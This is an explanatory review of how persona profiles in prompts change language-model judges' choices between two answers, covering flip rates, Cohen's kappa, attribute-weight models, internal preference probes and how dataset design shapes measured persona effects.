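# Which Preference Judgments Persona Prompts Change in Language Models

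## Asking a language model to judge as someone else

Developers train and test chat assistants partly on judgments about which of two answers is better. Human annotators used to make most of these judgments, but now a large language model, the kind of program that runs the assistants, often makes them. In a variant called persona conditioning, researchers add a short description of a person (a profile or persona) to the model's prompt, the text the model receives, and ask which answer that person would choose. A model that chooses on behalf of the person described is a simulated user. Changing the profile changes only some of the model's judgments, and which ones change determines how far simulated users can stand in for real people who disagree.

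### One request, two answers, one profile

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) contains a typical prompt. It first tells the model to select the answer that a certain user would most likely prefer. The user's profile follows, which for one dataset lists age, sex, race, countries of birth and residence, employment, education, marital status and religion. The prompt then gives the user's request and a preference pair, which consists of two candidate answers labeled A and B. The model replies with one letter as its verdict and, in one version, adds a number from 1 to 100 for its certainty.

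Profiles can also be written as prose descriptions. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) had the model gpt-6-luna play students who compare two tutors' answers to the same question. One profile describes a software engineer who wants to see a small case worked through with numbers, and another describes a history graduate student who learns by having to explain what an idea means. As the engineer, the model preferred the tutor who works through examples on 78% of questions. As the history student, it preferred the Socratic tutor on 97%. These are easy conditions because both profiles ask for those styles almost outright. Even so, gpt-6-luna leaned towards whichever answer came first, so Puech and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and with both assignments of the letters labelling the answers, sampling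 sixteen choices each time.

If the prompt includes no profile and only asks which answer is better, the model gives its default judgment. Researchers can measure a profile's effect by comparing the model's judgments under that profile with its default judgments, or with its judgments under a different profile.

### Why researchers simulate users

Assistants usually learn people's preferences through a reward model, a program trained on preference pairs to score the preferred answer higher. The score is a function r(x, y) of the request x and the answer y. In *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) write the personalised version as r(x, y, u), where u is the user, so the same answer to the same request can score high for one person and low for another. Learning this function requires judgments from many different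 people, and researchers cannot ask the same people again for every new experiment. Synthetic collections address this problem, including the one that Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built from 1,586 invented profiles in *PERSONA*.

The disagreement that u is meant to capture is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations in two human-labelled datasets and found that annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In theory, a reward model without u should average the preferences of the two groups. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who wants a formal answer and another who wants a casual one. The two answers end up with nearly equal scores, and neither user gets what they want. Zhang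 and colleagues' reward models seem to do worse than this, because they favoured one answer on divisive pairs about as firmly as on pairs where everybody agreed.

If profiles leave the verdicts unchanged, the function again does not depend on u. A file of verdicts from a thousand simulated users then contains the model's default opinion a thousand times. A developer who reads that file as a survey will mistake this repetition for agreement among users.

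Still, a model is sometimes right not to change its judgment when given a persona. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models given no profile predicted personal preferences with 70–75% accuracy. It attributes this to shared preferences, since users with very particular wishes also tend to like clear structure and usable advice. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the related hypothesis that profiles should help most on survey questions where people's answers vary a lot, and least where answers hardly vary, because the default response is already the best guess there.

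### Four kinds of question

In a style question, the choice between two answers depends on length, tone, format or wording. In one example from MultiPref, somebody asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer is a 356-word list of factors, and the other is 53 words long. Zhang and colleagues counted verbosity among the causes of 38% of the MultiPref disagreements they examined.

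In a taste question, the choice between answers depends on what a person likes. For example, someone asks how to spend a free Saturday, and one answer suggests a hill walk while another of the same length and tone suggests a film festival.

A correctness question is one that the model treats as having a right answer. For example, a user asks for 3 × 9 − 7, and the model compares an answer of 20 with an answer of 6, which comes from subtracting first. Models also treat many judgments of relevance and helpfulness as if they had right answers.

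A contested value question is one that informed people disagree about because their values differ. For example, someone asks whether the country should admit more immigrants, and one answer argues for it and the other against.

Researchers can build pairs that isolate one of these. For *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote profiles that state a person's values, taken from World Values Survey responses, and their style preferences. In the style pairs, both answers take the same stance, but one has the wordiness, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth the person prefers and the other has the opposite. In the value pairs, the answers take opposed stances, and the researchers separately control whether the styles also differ.

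Everyday requests rarely fit just one type of question. Suppose a user writes that a brother borrowed money two years ago and has never mentioned it since, and asks whether to confront him at a family dinner. Answer A is long and gentle, and advises saying nothing at dinner for the sake of the relationship. Answer B advises, in four blunt sentences, naming the sum and asking for a repayment date. Choosing between them is a style question, because one answer is warm and the other curt, and also a contested value question, because people disagree about what relatives owe one another. A model may treat it as a correctness question if one piece of advice seems more likely to get the money back. For some users, the choice will depend on whether they enjoy an argument, which is a matter of taste. If adding a profile of a devout grandmother changes the model's verdict from B to A, that change alone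 cannot show whether the model switched because of her values or because it assumed that grandmothers like gentle prose.

A case in *JudgeProfile* (2026) has the same structure. Seven people compared two answers, and all found A warmer and B more direct. They split three to four on which was better, while 21 language models preferred A by 15 to 6. Answer A breaks off partway in the source data, which may have lost it some human votes. The seven people agreed on the answers' qualities but differed on how much each quality should count (its attribute weight).

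### Whether the verdict moved, and whether it fits the person

A persona simulation is faithful if the model's verdict matches that of the real person or group described. To test this, a researcher needs to know what that person or group chose. A change from the model's default verdict isn't enough to show that the simulation works.

Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, measured separately how much profiles change a model's labels and how accurate those labels are. They gave 17 models, including InstructGPT and Flan-T5, profiles made of gender, race, age, education and political affiliation, and had them label texts for toxicity, hate speech, stance and sentiment. In the extreme cases, with the small model Dolly-V2, profiles changed more than 80% of the labels. The correlation between change and accuracy was −0.16 (p = 0.08), too weak to distinguish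 from zero. The models are long out of date and the task was labelling, so the figures are weak evidence about current judges, but the distinction between change and accuracy holds for any model.

With two answers and a known human choice, every flipped verdict moves either towards the person's choice or away from it. Let t be the share of pairs that flip towards that choice and a the share that flip away. The flip rate is t + a, while accuracy changes by t − a. If a profile flips 40% of the verdicts, half in each direction, accuracy stays the same.

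Dong and colleagues compared the model's judgments with real users' own choices. On PRISM, a collection of conversations with feedback from participants in 75 countries, accuracy was 68.5% without a profile and 72.8% with one. (They credit both figures to the model Command R+, though the second matches the paper's GPT-4 result.) So t − a was 4.3 points, and t + a remains unknown. They attribute the high accuracy without a profile to large differences in quality between the answers.

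Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to give way when a user pushes back, has the same problem with its main metric. Huang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* that a single flip rate combines cases where a model corrects a mistake with cases where it abandons a right answer.

A model's judgments can also change when the profile gives no reason for the change. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed only a simulated user's appetite for risk and found that the models' choices on unrelated matters, such as the colour of a phone case, shifted too. Even when the profile stated that the user had no preference on the unrelated matter, choices shifted noticeably in 38% to 76% of the test scenarios, depending on which of five open-weight models was used. A researcher who measured only whether choices changed would count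 these shifts as responsiveness to the profile.

Studies also differ in whose judgments they treat as the person's. Puech and colleagues had no real students, so two of the researchers read the profiles and judged what each student would prefer. Across 204 comparisons, gpt-6-luna agreed with one of them 74.0% of the time and with the other 73.0%, while the two agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. This tests whether the model reads a profile as a careful human reader would, and Puech and colleagues say that their data are not evidence of what real students want. A model can match human readers and still often be wrong about the real person, as a survey test by Dong and colleagues shows. Crowd workers guessed real respondents' answers from their profiles, and the majority guess was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. Both were wrong on more than a third of the questions,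 probably because the profiles did not contain enough information.

A model can match the consensus of a group and still misjudge what a particular member would say. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests how well a model can predict the verdicts of 32 individual annotators. Showing the model examples of an annotator's earlier judgments, in some versions with the annotator's spoken reasons, raised accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points over the default judgment.

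### Flip rate and Cohen's kappa on ten verdicts

The flip rate is the share of preference pairs on which adding or changing a profile reverses the model's verdict. Here are ten invented pairs, each with the model's default verdict, its verdict under a profile, and the choice of the real person the profile describes.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
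| Default judgment | A | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| With profile | A | A | A | A | B | B | A | B | B | B |
| Real person | A | A | A | B | A | A | A | B | B | A |

The profile reverses the verdicts on pairs 5, 6 and 7, a flip rate of 30%. Only the flip on pair 7 makes the verdict match the person's choice. The default verdicts match the person's choices on seven pairs and the profiled verdicts match on six, so the profile makes the verdicts less faithful to the person.

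Raw agreement of this kind flatters a judge when one option is more popular. The real person picked A seven times out of ten, and a judge that answered A every time without reading anything would also agree on 70% of pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write p for the observed agreement and e for the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each party picks A and B. Then

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e),

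which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The default picks A six times and the person seven, so e = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 and κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / 0.46, or about 0.35. With the profile, A and B come up five times each, e is 0.50, and κ falls to (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20. For the judge that always answers A, e is 0.70 and κ is exactly 0.

Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference. The 69.6% agreement between the two authors in the tutoring study corresponds to a kappa of 0.39, and gpt-6-luna's 74.0% to 0.48. Sorting disagreements by cause, as Zhang and colleagues did, also requires judgment. Three of them labelled the same examples and reached kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 on the two collections, partly because the disagreement over a pair often has several causes.

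Kappa can also measure how far a profile shifts the model's verdicts from its defaults, in which case a lower value means that the profile had more influence. Between the default and profiled verdicts in the table, agreement is 0.70, e is 0.50 and κ is 0.40. A faithful simulation of an unusual person would produce a low kappa against the default verdicts and a high one against the real person's.

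Both measures need a control for noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeatedly gave GPT-4o-mini the same pairs, with no profile in the prompt, and found flip rates from 0% on two knowledge questions to 46% on a coding question. If a profile appears to flip three verdicts in ten, noise alone could therefore be the cause. A researcher has to run the default at least twice and check whether adding the profile reverses more verdicts than repeating the default does.

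### The claim under examination

The claim is that a model simulating different people reproduces their disagreements only on surface preferences. Profiles would change its verdicts about style, tone and taste, but its verdicts about correctness, helpfulness and contested values would stay close to its default. This suspicion comes partly from work by Ghate and colleagues, who tested six judges and reward models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When an answer had the right values but the wrong style, the models still tended to judge by style.

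The claim would be much less plausible if profiles reversed verdicts on helpfulness or accuracy more often than repeat runs do, and in the direction of real people's choices. It would also be much less plausible if verdicts on political and moral questions matched the choices of the people described about as closely as verdicts on style do. The claim would also fail if style verdicts changed a great deal without matching anyone's choices.

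A lower flip rate on correctness questions is weak support by itself, since people may also agree more about them. Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified request played a part in over 75% of human disagreements, so a simulation in which most flips concern surface features might match the annotators well. The support would be stronger if the simulation fell further short of human disagreement on correctness and contested values than on style.

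## How a profile can change a choice between two answers

Adding a profile can reverse a model's choice by changing either of two stages of judgment, which *JudgeProfile* calls perception and prioritization. The model first compares the answers on individual attributes, such as warmth or factual accuracy, and then weighs the differences to pick a winner. With a profile, it may compare the answers differently, for instance by rating one as less accurate than before, or it may make the same comparison but give some differences more weight.

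### Attribute comparisons and weights

Write d for the list of comparisons. Each entry is +1 if answer A has more of the attribute, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the judge finds no clear difference. A second list, w, holds the attribute weights. The probability that the judge picks A is then

P(A) = σ(b + w·d), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·d multiplies each comparison by its weight and adds up the results. The logistic function σ turns that total into a probability, so a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a positive total favours A. The constant b is a bias towards A that does not depend on the attributes, such as a tendency to choose whichever answer comes first.

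To estimate the weights, the researchers collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources and ran 21 judges on them, ranging from a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters to Kimi-K3 with 2.8 trillion. Each judge gave an overall verdict on every pair. In separate prompts, it also compared the two answers on 87 attributes, seeing them in both orders for each attribute. Logistic regression found the weights that best predict a judge's verdicts from its own comparisons. For the 19 judges in the main analysis, the formula predicted about 82% of verdicts correctly. The weights describe how a judge behaves, but the model may not compute anything like this sum internally.

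Judges agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons when they picked different winners, and on 91.9% when they picked the same one. One pair of answers responds to a request for the best home workout. Answer A says the best workout depends on the person and recommends seeing a doctor or a trainer, while B lists exercises. The 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better. All 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight found A more insightful.

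The seven people who split over a warmer and a more direct answer disagreed in the same way on other pairs. Across the 21 pairs that had divided the models, they agreed with one another on 57.6% of overall choices but 92.8% of attribute comparisons. The researchers picked these pairs because the differences were easy to see, so the human results show that such disagreements occur but not how common they are.

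The 85.9% figure excludes two small judges that chose the second answer about 80% of the time. It also counts only comparisons on which each judge gave the same answer in both orders, which were about 22% of the comparisons where the two judges had picked different winners. With a single order and no such filter, agreement drops to 69.5%. Across all pairs, judges then agree no more about attributes than about winners (76.5% against 76.7%). So judges agree on differences that are plain enough for both to report twice, but they still disagree about many of the subtler ones.

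There is still good evidence that the weights differ. When the researchers replaced every judge's own comparisons with the majority's and refitted the weights, two judges' weights correlated at only 0.575 on average, and the formula predicted verdicts almost as well as before. Estimates of each judge's weights from two halves of the data also nearly matched. More directly, when two judges agreed on every attribute both had clearly compared, with at least 20 such attributes, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. Some of these disagreements may come from attributes that one judge left undecided, because the rate falls to 7.5% when the minimum is 40 shared attributes.

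### When new weights reverse a verdict

Suppose b is zero and a profile changes only the weights, from w to w + Δw. The default margin is w·d, which is positive when A wins. With the profile, the margin becomes w·d + Δw·d. The verdict therefore flips only if Δw·d has the opposite sign to w·d and a larger absolute value.

Attributes on which the two answers are equal don't affect the choice, because their entry in d is 0. For example, a profile of somebody who cares a lot about brevity can't reverse a choice between two answers of the same length.

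In an invented example, a judge gives correctness a weight of 3.0, warmth 0.8 and brevity 0.6, and compares answers to a pupil who asks for 3 × 9 − 7. In the first pair, answer A is correct (20) but long and dry, while answer B is short and friendly but wrong. Without a profile, A wins by 3.0 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.6. If a profile of a nervous pupil who gives up on long texts doubles both style weights, A still wins, by 3.0 − 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.2. In the second pair, both answers are correct, but A adds some encouragement and B is a single line. Without a profile, A wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If a profile of an impatient engineer doubles the weight on brevity, B wins by 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

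| Pair | Weights | Margin | P(A) | More likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct, B warmer and briefer | Default | 1.6 | 0.83 | A |
| A correct, B warmer and briefer | Warmth and brevity doubled | 0.2 | 0.55 | A |
| Both correct, A warmer, B briefer | Default | 0.2 | 0.55 | A |
| Both correct, A warmer, B briefer | Brevity doubled | −0.4 | 0.40 | B |

In the first pair, the profile changes the margin by −1.4, which is just short of enough to flip the choice. A flip would require style weights more than 2.14 times their default values, or a correctness weight below 1.4. An ordinary profile seems unlikely to make a right answer count for less than half as much. In the second pair, a change of only −0.6 is enough because the answers tie on the attribute with the most weight.

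A profile that changes the judge's weights in the same way on every question will still flip more verdicts on style questions than on correctness questions. So even if the correctness verdicts don't change, the profile may have considerably influenced how the judge weighed the answers. This matters for the claim that simulated disagreement survives only on surface preferences.

The example's weights are invented, but the fitted ones have the same order. With signs ignored and each judge's weights scaled to average 1, the weight on final-answer correctness averaged 3.9 across the 21 judges, compared with 1.4 for warmth and 1.3 for conciseness. With those values, the style weights in the first pair would need to rise by only about half to reverse the choice. But a correct answer usually also does better on related attributes such as logical validity, which would widen its margin again. The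 starting weights also vary a good deal between models. Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, and Mistral-Small-24B gave its largest positive weight to formatting. The same profile could therefore reverse the choice for one judge but not for another.

The flip rate can mislead even when a repeated default run is used to control for noise. If the invented judge drew each verdict at random with the probabilities in the table, two default runs on the first pair would disagree 28% of the time, and a default run and a profiled run would disagree 47% of the time. On the second pair, the figures would be 50% and 51%. The flip rate therefore rises sharply on the first pair, where the more likely verdict stayed the same, but barely moves on the second, where it changed. Real judges may be steadier, since the fitted probabilities also reflect the formula's errors. Still, this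 example is a reason to record more than flips, either how often each answer wins over many runs or the probabilities the model assigns to the two letters.

The formula needs additional attributes to cover questions of taste, because none of the 87 records whether an answer suggests a hill walk or a film festival. Without a profile, the model probably gives that difference little weight, so the margin is near zero if the two answers are otherwise equal. A profile that mentions a love of hiking increases that weight, so even a mild preference should decide the choice.

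The list also has no attribute for the side an answer takes on a contested question, so the weight of that attribute is unknown. If a model has no strong default leaning on immigration, a profile that states a position should easily determine the choice. If the model treats one position as harmful, the result could resemble that of a correctness question, because harmfulness had the largest fitted weight, at 5.4. The study didn't test either possibility.

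### What refitting the weights achieved

The researchers did show that changing only the weights can bring verdicts closer to an outside standard. They kept each judge's attribute comparisons fixed, fitted new weights to the preferred answers recorded in each data source, and tested the weights on held-out pairs. Average accuracy rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and every judge improved.

A large part of the gain comes from RM-Bench, a test for reward models. The sample from it always paired a plain right answer with a more elaborate, formatted wrong one. New weights could exploit that pattern, and accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 65% to 94%. Without RM-Bench, the average gain is 3.99 points.

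Refitting had mixed results elsewhere. It made almost no difference on the human ratings in HelpSteer2 (0.11 points), and accuracy fell by 2.35 points on JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on correctness. That drop may be partly because reweighting can't do much for a judge that is wrong about which answer is correct, but accuracy rose by 7.84 points on PPE Best-of-K, which also has correctness labels.

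These results compare judges with one another and with recorded labels. None of the 21 models received a profile, so we can only infer that a profile works by changing weights. The inference is reasonable because different weights produce different verdicts from the same comparisons, and many profiles read like instructions about what to value. A profile could also affect the comparisons themselves.

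### When the comparison itself changes

Judges agreed much less about some attributes than they did on average. When two of the 21 judges picked different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They agreed 92.5% of the time on verbosity and 86.0% on warmth. When they picked the same winner, agreement on factual accuracy was 86.9%, while agreement on verbosity was almost unchanged at 93.5%.

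Part of this gap is expected, because accuracy has a large weight in the formula. Judges that disagree about accuracy will often pick different winners, so selecting pairs with different winners selects for disagreements about accuracy. Judges may also rate an answer as more accurate because they already favor it for other reasons. The figures can't separate these explanations. Under either one, judges may differ in what they take to be true as well as in what they value.

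The researchers also took each judge's fitted formula and replaced either its weights or its attribute comparisons with another judge's. Using the weights of Qwen3.5-27B lowered the accuracy of the predicted verdicts from 82.2% to 79.9%, and replacing the attribute comparisons lowered it to 73.9%. The two replacements differ in size and kind, so the drops don't measure how much perception and weighting each contribute to disagreement, but they are further reason not to assume that all judges perceive the answers the same way.

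If a profile changes the comparisons by Δd as well as the weights, the new margin is (w + Δw)·(d + Δd). A small change in the comparison on a heavily weighted attribute can then move the margin more than a large change on a lightly weighted one. In the first arithmetic pair, suppose the profile leaves every weight unchanged but the judge now finds both answers equally correct. The margin drops from 1.6 to −1.4 and P(A) falls to 0.20, so B becomes the preferred answer.

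That result would be undesirable in arithmetic, but a faithful simulation might require it in other cases. A parent who distrusts vaccines may prefer one answer about measles because it seems more accurate to them, and a pharmacist may reject an answer because of a dosing error that most readers would miss. A model that only adjusts how much weight it gives each criterion would not capture either reason, even if it sometimes chose the same answer as the person.

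The nearest thing to a profile in *JudgeProfile* is a rubric of six criteria that the researchers wrote into the prompt. If a rubric only changed the weights, a judge's original attribute comparisons should predict its new verdicts about as well as its old ones. They predicted the new verdicts slightly less well for all four judges tested, by 2.6 to 3.5 points. The rubric may have altered some comparisons, or it may have led the judge to combine them in a way that no fixed set of weights can capture. *JudgeProfile* describes a test that would help distinguish these explanations, in which researchers ask for the attribute comparisons again with the new prompt and count how many of the stable ones reverse. The same test would work for profiles.

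Research on search engines uses models to judge how relevant a document is to a query. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that role-play instructions changed a model's rankings but were only weakly entangled with its internal representations of the queries and documents. That would fit a profile that changes how the model evaluates the text but has little effect on how it interprets it.

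The second finding concerns what a model internally treats as true. Earlier work had found that true and false statements differ along a roughly straight line in a model's internal representations. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that when a model takes on a persona with the worldview of another historical period, its internal representation of truth moves part of the way towards the persona's beliefs. So a profile might change perception a little, even on matters of fact. Neither finding is about choosing between two answers for a described user.

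### A preference vector inside the model

The formula is fitted only to the verdicts, so it can't show whether a profile changes anything inside the model that resembles a preference. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for something resembling a preference inside two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model repeatedly choose which of two tasks to carry out, from a pool of 6,000 that included everyday requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, which is higher the more reliably the model picks that task over others.

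Gilg and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned coefficient and adds up the products. They call the list of coefficients the preference vector. On tasks outside the training set, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

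The score for a task changed when the prompt changed what the model preferred. The researchers added instructions such as "you adore cheese" or the opposite, and compared the change in a task's score with the change in how often the model chose it. For tasks about the subject of the instruction, the correlation was about 0.95. It was still 0.88 when the instructions gave the model reasons both to choose a task and to avoid it, such as a mathematics problem about cheese for a model told that it loves cheese and finds mathematics tedious. The prompt doesn't determine the choice in such cases, and the score rose or fell with the model's choices.

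Another test used a prompt more like the profiles in preference data. The prompt contained a ten-sentence biography, and the researchers changed only the sentence that gave the person's interest. They scored how the model internally valued each of 50 tasks. The task that matched the interest had the largest change in score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

The vector can also control Gemma's choice. Adding it to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other raised the chance that Gemma picked the first task to about 99%. Reversing the signs lowered that chance to about 1%. The same method had hardly any effect on Qwen. Removing the vector from Gemma's activations altogether left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged, so other parts of the model must also carry the preference.

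The vector seems closer to the final margin than to any one comparison. With no persona, the probe scored true statements higher than false ones, but a prompt describing a compulsive liar reversed this on Gemma. The probe measures how favourably the model treats something in its current role, and a liar favours falsehoods, so the reversal needn't mean that the model took the false statements to be true. For political statements, Qwen's scores switched sides between a Democratic and a Republican persona, while Gemma's gap between the two sides was large for the Democrat and close to zero for the Republican.

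These experiments differ considerably from simulating users. The models chose tasks to perform, and the instructions addressed them directly ("you adore cheese"). A prompt that asks which answer a certain user would prefer is about someone else's preference, so the model could predict that person's choice without any change in its own preferences.

### Is there a fixed default beneath every persona?

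A model's verdicts may keep returning to the default because the model really prefers it and a persona only hides that preference. Gilg and colleagues discuss a version of this idea, the "Shoggoth" picture, in which a single underlying agent wears every persona as a mask. They tested it by applying a probe trained on one persona to another.

The study tested six personas and the Assistant, the study's name for the model with no persona prompt. The clearest case is a persona named Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty. His task preferences correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's, at −0.146. The Assistant's probe still made predictions that correlated with Kross's choices at +0.243, whereas a probe that could detect only the Assistant's preferences should have done about as badly as −0.146. For every combination of personas, the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas'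 preferences would allow. The personas therefore seem to share part of the mechanism that represents a preference, even when they prefer opposite things.

The sharing is only partial. A correlation of 0.243 is weak, and each probe's errors leaned towards the persona it was trained on. The researchers then tested whether anything else influenced the predictions after accounting for both personas involved. The remainder most resembled the mathematician's preferences, whereas it should have most resembled the Assistant's if those underlay every other persona's preferences. The Assistant came second and was hard to tell apart from two other personas.

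This is evidence against a single hidden set of preferences, but it comes from only seven sets of preferences in one model, Gemma-3-27B. Preferences that come from training rather than a prompt gave conflicting results. In the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the probe transferred to all eleven characters that other researchers had trained into it. When Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, transfer between the original model and the sadistic one was close to zero in both directions.

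A model's default can also return even if it was not present throughout. Gemma, prompted to play Kross, refused the role when asked what makes a life meaningful and replied that it was a harmless AI assistant. Its safety training overrode the persona on that question, although the same persona had reversed many of its choices between tasks. A profile may likewise change answers to some kinds of question but not others.

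The formula doesn't require a hidden default either. Any new set of weights can be written as the old set plus a change, whether the model adjusts its usual priorities or builds new ones for each persona. An unchanged correctness verdict therefore doesn't prove that a hidden default exists, because the new weights may not have shifted the margin far enough to reverse the verdict.

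## How test design affects the measured influence of a profile

Giving a criterion more weight changes nothing if the two answers tie on it, so whether a profile's weights reverse a verdict depends on the answers being compared. Researchers choose those answers and what to compare the profiled verdict with, such as a default run or another person's profile. Depending on these choices, the same model can seem to follow profiles almost perfectly or hardly at all.

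### Answers rewritten to suit the profile

The design of the *PERSONA* dataset almost guarantees a large effect. Castricato and colleagues built its 1,586 profiles from census survey records of individual Americans. They added personality scores, values, quirks and mannerisms, and had GPT-4 fill in the open-ended parts and remove contradictory profiles. One profile describes a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, who votes Democrat, gardens and talks with her hands.

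The researchers started with 8,011 requests from PRISM. They dropped any without a question mark or with fewer than five words, then used GPT-4 to remove those unlikely to divide opinion. This left 3,868, so the dataset contains few requests for which a profile should make no difference.

Each pair started with a request and a profile drawn at random. GPT-4 first answered the request without seeing the profile. It then received the profile and its first answer, criticised the answer from the persona's point of view and rewrote it. The dataset records the rewrite as the answer the persona prefers. It contains 200 pairs for each profile, or 317,200 in total.

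The researchers had so far only assumed that the persona would prefer the tailored rewrite. To check, they had GPT-4 play the persona and choose between the rewrite and the generic answer. It chose the rewrite 96% of the time, but GPT-4 had also written both answers.

The 96% is hard to interpret without a default judgment on the same pairs. A second draft written after a critique may be better, and GPT-4 might pick it without a profile. If it did so 90% of the time, the profiles would account for a net change of 6 points, compared with 46 points if it did so half the time. The reward models in *Personalized RewardBench* showed that high accuracy without a profile is quite possible.

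Length is another problem, because a judge could do very well on this dataset by always picking the shorter answer, without reading the profiles. The critique prompt described every persona to GPT-4 as liking short answers and hating long suggestions, and the revision prompt then required fewer tokens than the original.

Even if the default run split evenly and the lengths matched, the result would not carry over to answers written independently of the profile. GPT-4 rewrites the answer after seeing the profile, so the differences it adds (d in the previous section's formula) are on attributes that matter to this persona, and they all favour the rewrite. Suppose the retired gardener asks whether her city should close a street to cars. A rewrite for her might stress green space and neighbourhood life. Two ordinary assistants might both cover traffic, trade and air quality, and if the only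 real difference is that one uses bullet points, her profile gives her little reason to prefer either answer.

With the same data, a researcher could run a better test by pairing a rewrite for one persona with a rewrite for another and having GPT-4 judge the pair as each persona. Both answers would be shortened second drafts, so a consistent difference between the two personas' verdicts would have to come from the profiles.

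Castricato and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with those of 80 people imitating 20 personas, and agreement mostly reached a kappa of 0.6 to 0.8. But the participants were choosing on behalf of a persona, and here too one answer had been tailored to that persona. As in the tutoring study, this agreement doesn't show that a real retired gardener would make the same choices.

### Profiles inferred from the answers

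Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, worked in the opposite direction, starting with pairs in which people had already favoured one answer. Nine models then wrote a one-sentence description of a user who would prefer the first answer and another of a user who would prefer the second. In one pair about taking brownies to a cake sale, a user who values simplicity might like the direct answer that most people chose, while a practical user might prefer the rejected answer, which also covers packaging.

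When GPT-4o received one of these profiles, it usually picked the answer that the profile was meant to explain. It did so 91% of the time for profiles written by Llama 3.1 405B, and the rate differed only slightly between answers people had chosen and answers they had rejected. A one-sentence profile is therefore often enough to make a judge favour an answer that people rejected.

The study also measured how often models changed their default judgments after seeing two opposing profiles. The researchers first asked each model which of two answers it preferred, presenting them in both orders. They then showed it both inferred profiles at once, along with the answers, and asked again. The models changed 36% of the default judgments that agreed with the human choice and 49% of those that favoured the answer people had rejected. These figures are not flip rates, because the models weren't judging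 as either user.

The single-profile result has a different weakness, because the profile can reveal the answer. In one example, the user asks for advice on hacking someone's identity. The inferred profile describes a security-conscious user who wants practical advice on self-protection and dislikes being told only what not to do. A reader could guess from this that one answer explains protection and the other refuses. When Balepur and colleagues tested assistants trained on such profiles, they recognised this problem and added a test with profiles inferred from similar requests. For the hacking request, the substitute profile describes an ethically minded user who puts legal and moral guidelines first, which reveals much less about the two answers.

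The choice of pairs also affects the measured influence of a profile. The researchers excluded answers labelled unsafe in one dataset and answers with fewer than ten upvotes in another, because they didn't want profiles of users who like harmful or inaccurate text. This is sensible for training an assistant, but it probably removes many pairs in which one answer is simply wrong. In the advice dataset BeaverTails, typical words in the profiles were "meticulous" for the chosen answers and "concise" for the rejected ones. The 91% may therefore reflect judgments about style more than judgments about correctness.

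### Candidate answers that differ where people do

Pairs of responses taken from ordinary assistants have the opposite problem, because they may contain nothing for people to disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the assistant only ever writes secular answers, people's choices between them can't reveal this difference.

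In a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests. Most of the answer sets varied along one of two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the second from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. People's choices spread widely along both dimensions in every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all their answers leaned secular and self-expressive, a range that covered only 41% of the people surveyed.

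Drawing several answers from the same model does not help much. On average across models, sets of four contained a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, did not consistently improve the results. Telling the model to write four answers together that represent diverse values raised the two figures to 60% and 53%.

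These figures limit how much a profile can affect choices. A simulated user who always wanted the traditional answer could choose it in 15% of the ordinary sets and 60% of the varied ones. The profile's measured effect could therefore quadruple from the ordinary sets to the varied ones without any change in how the model uses the profile.

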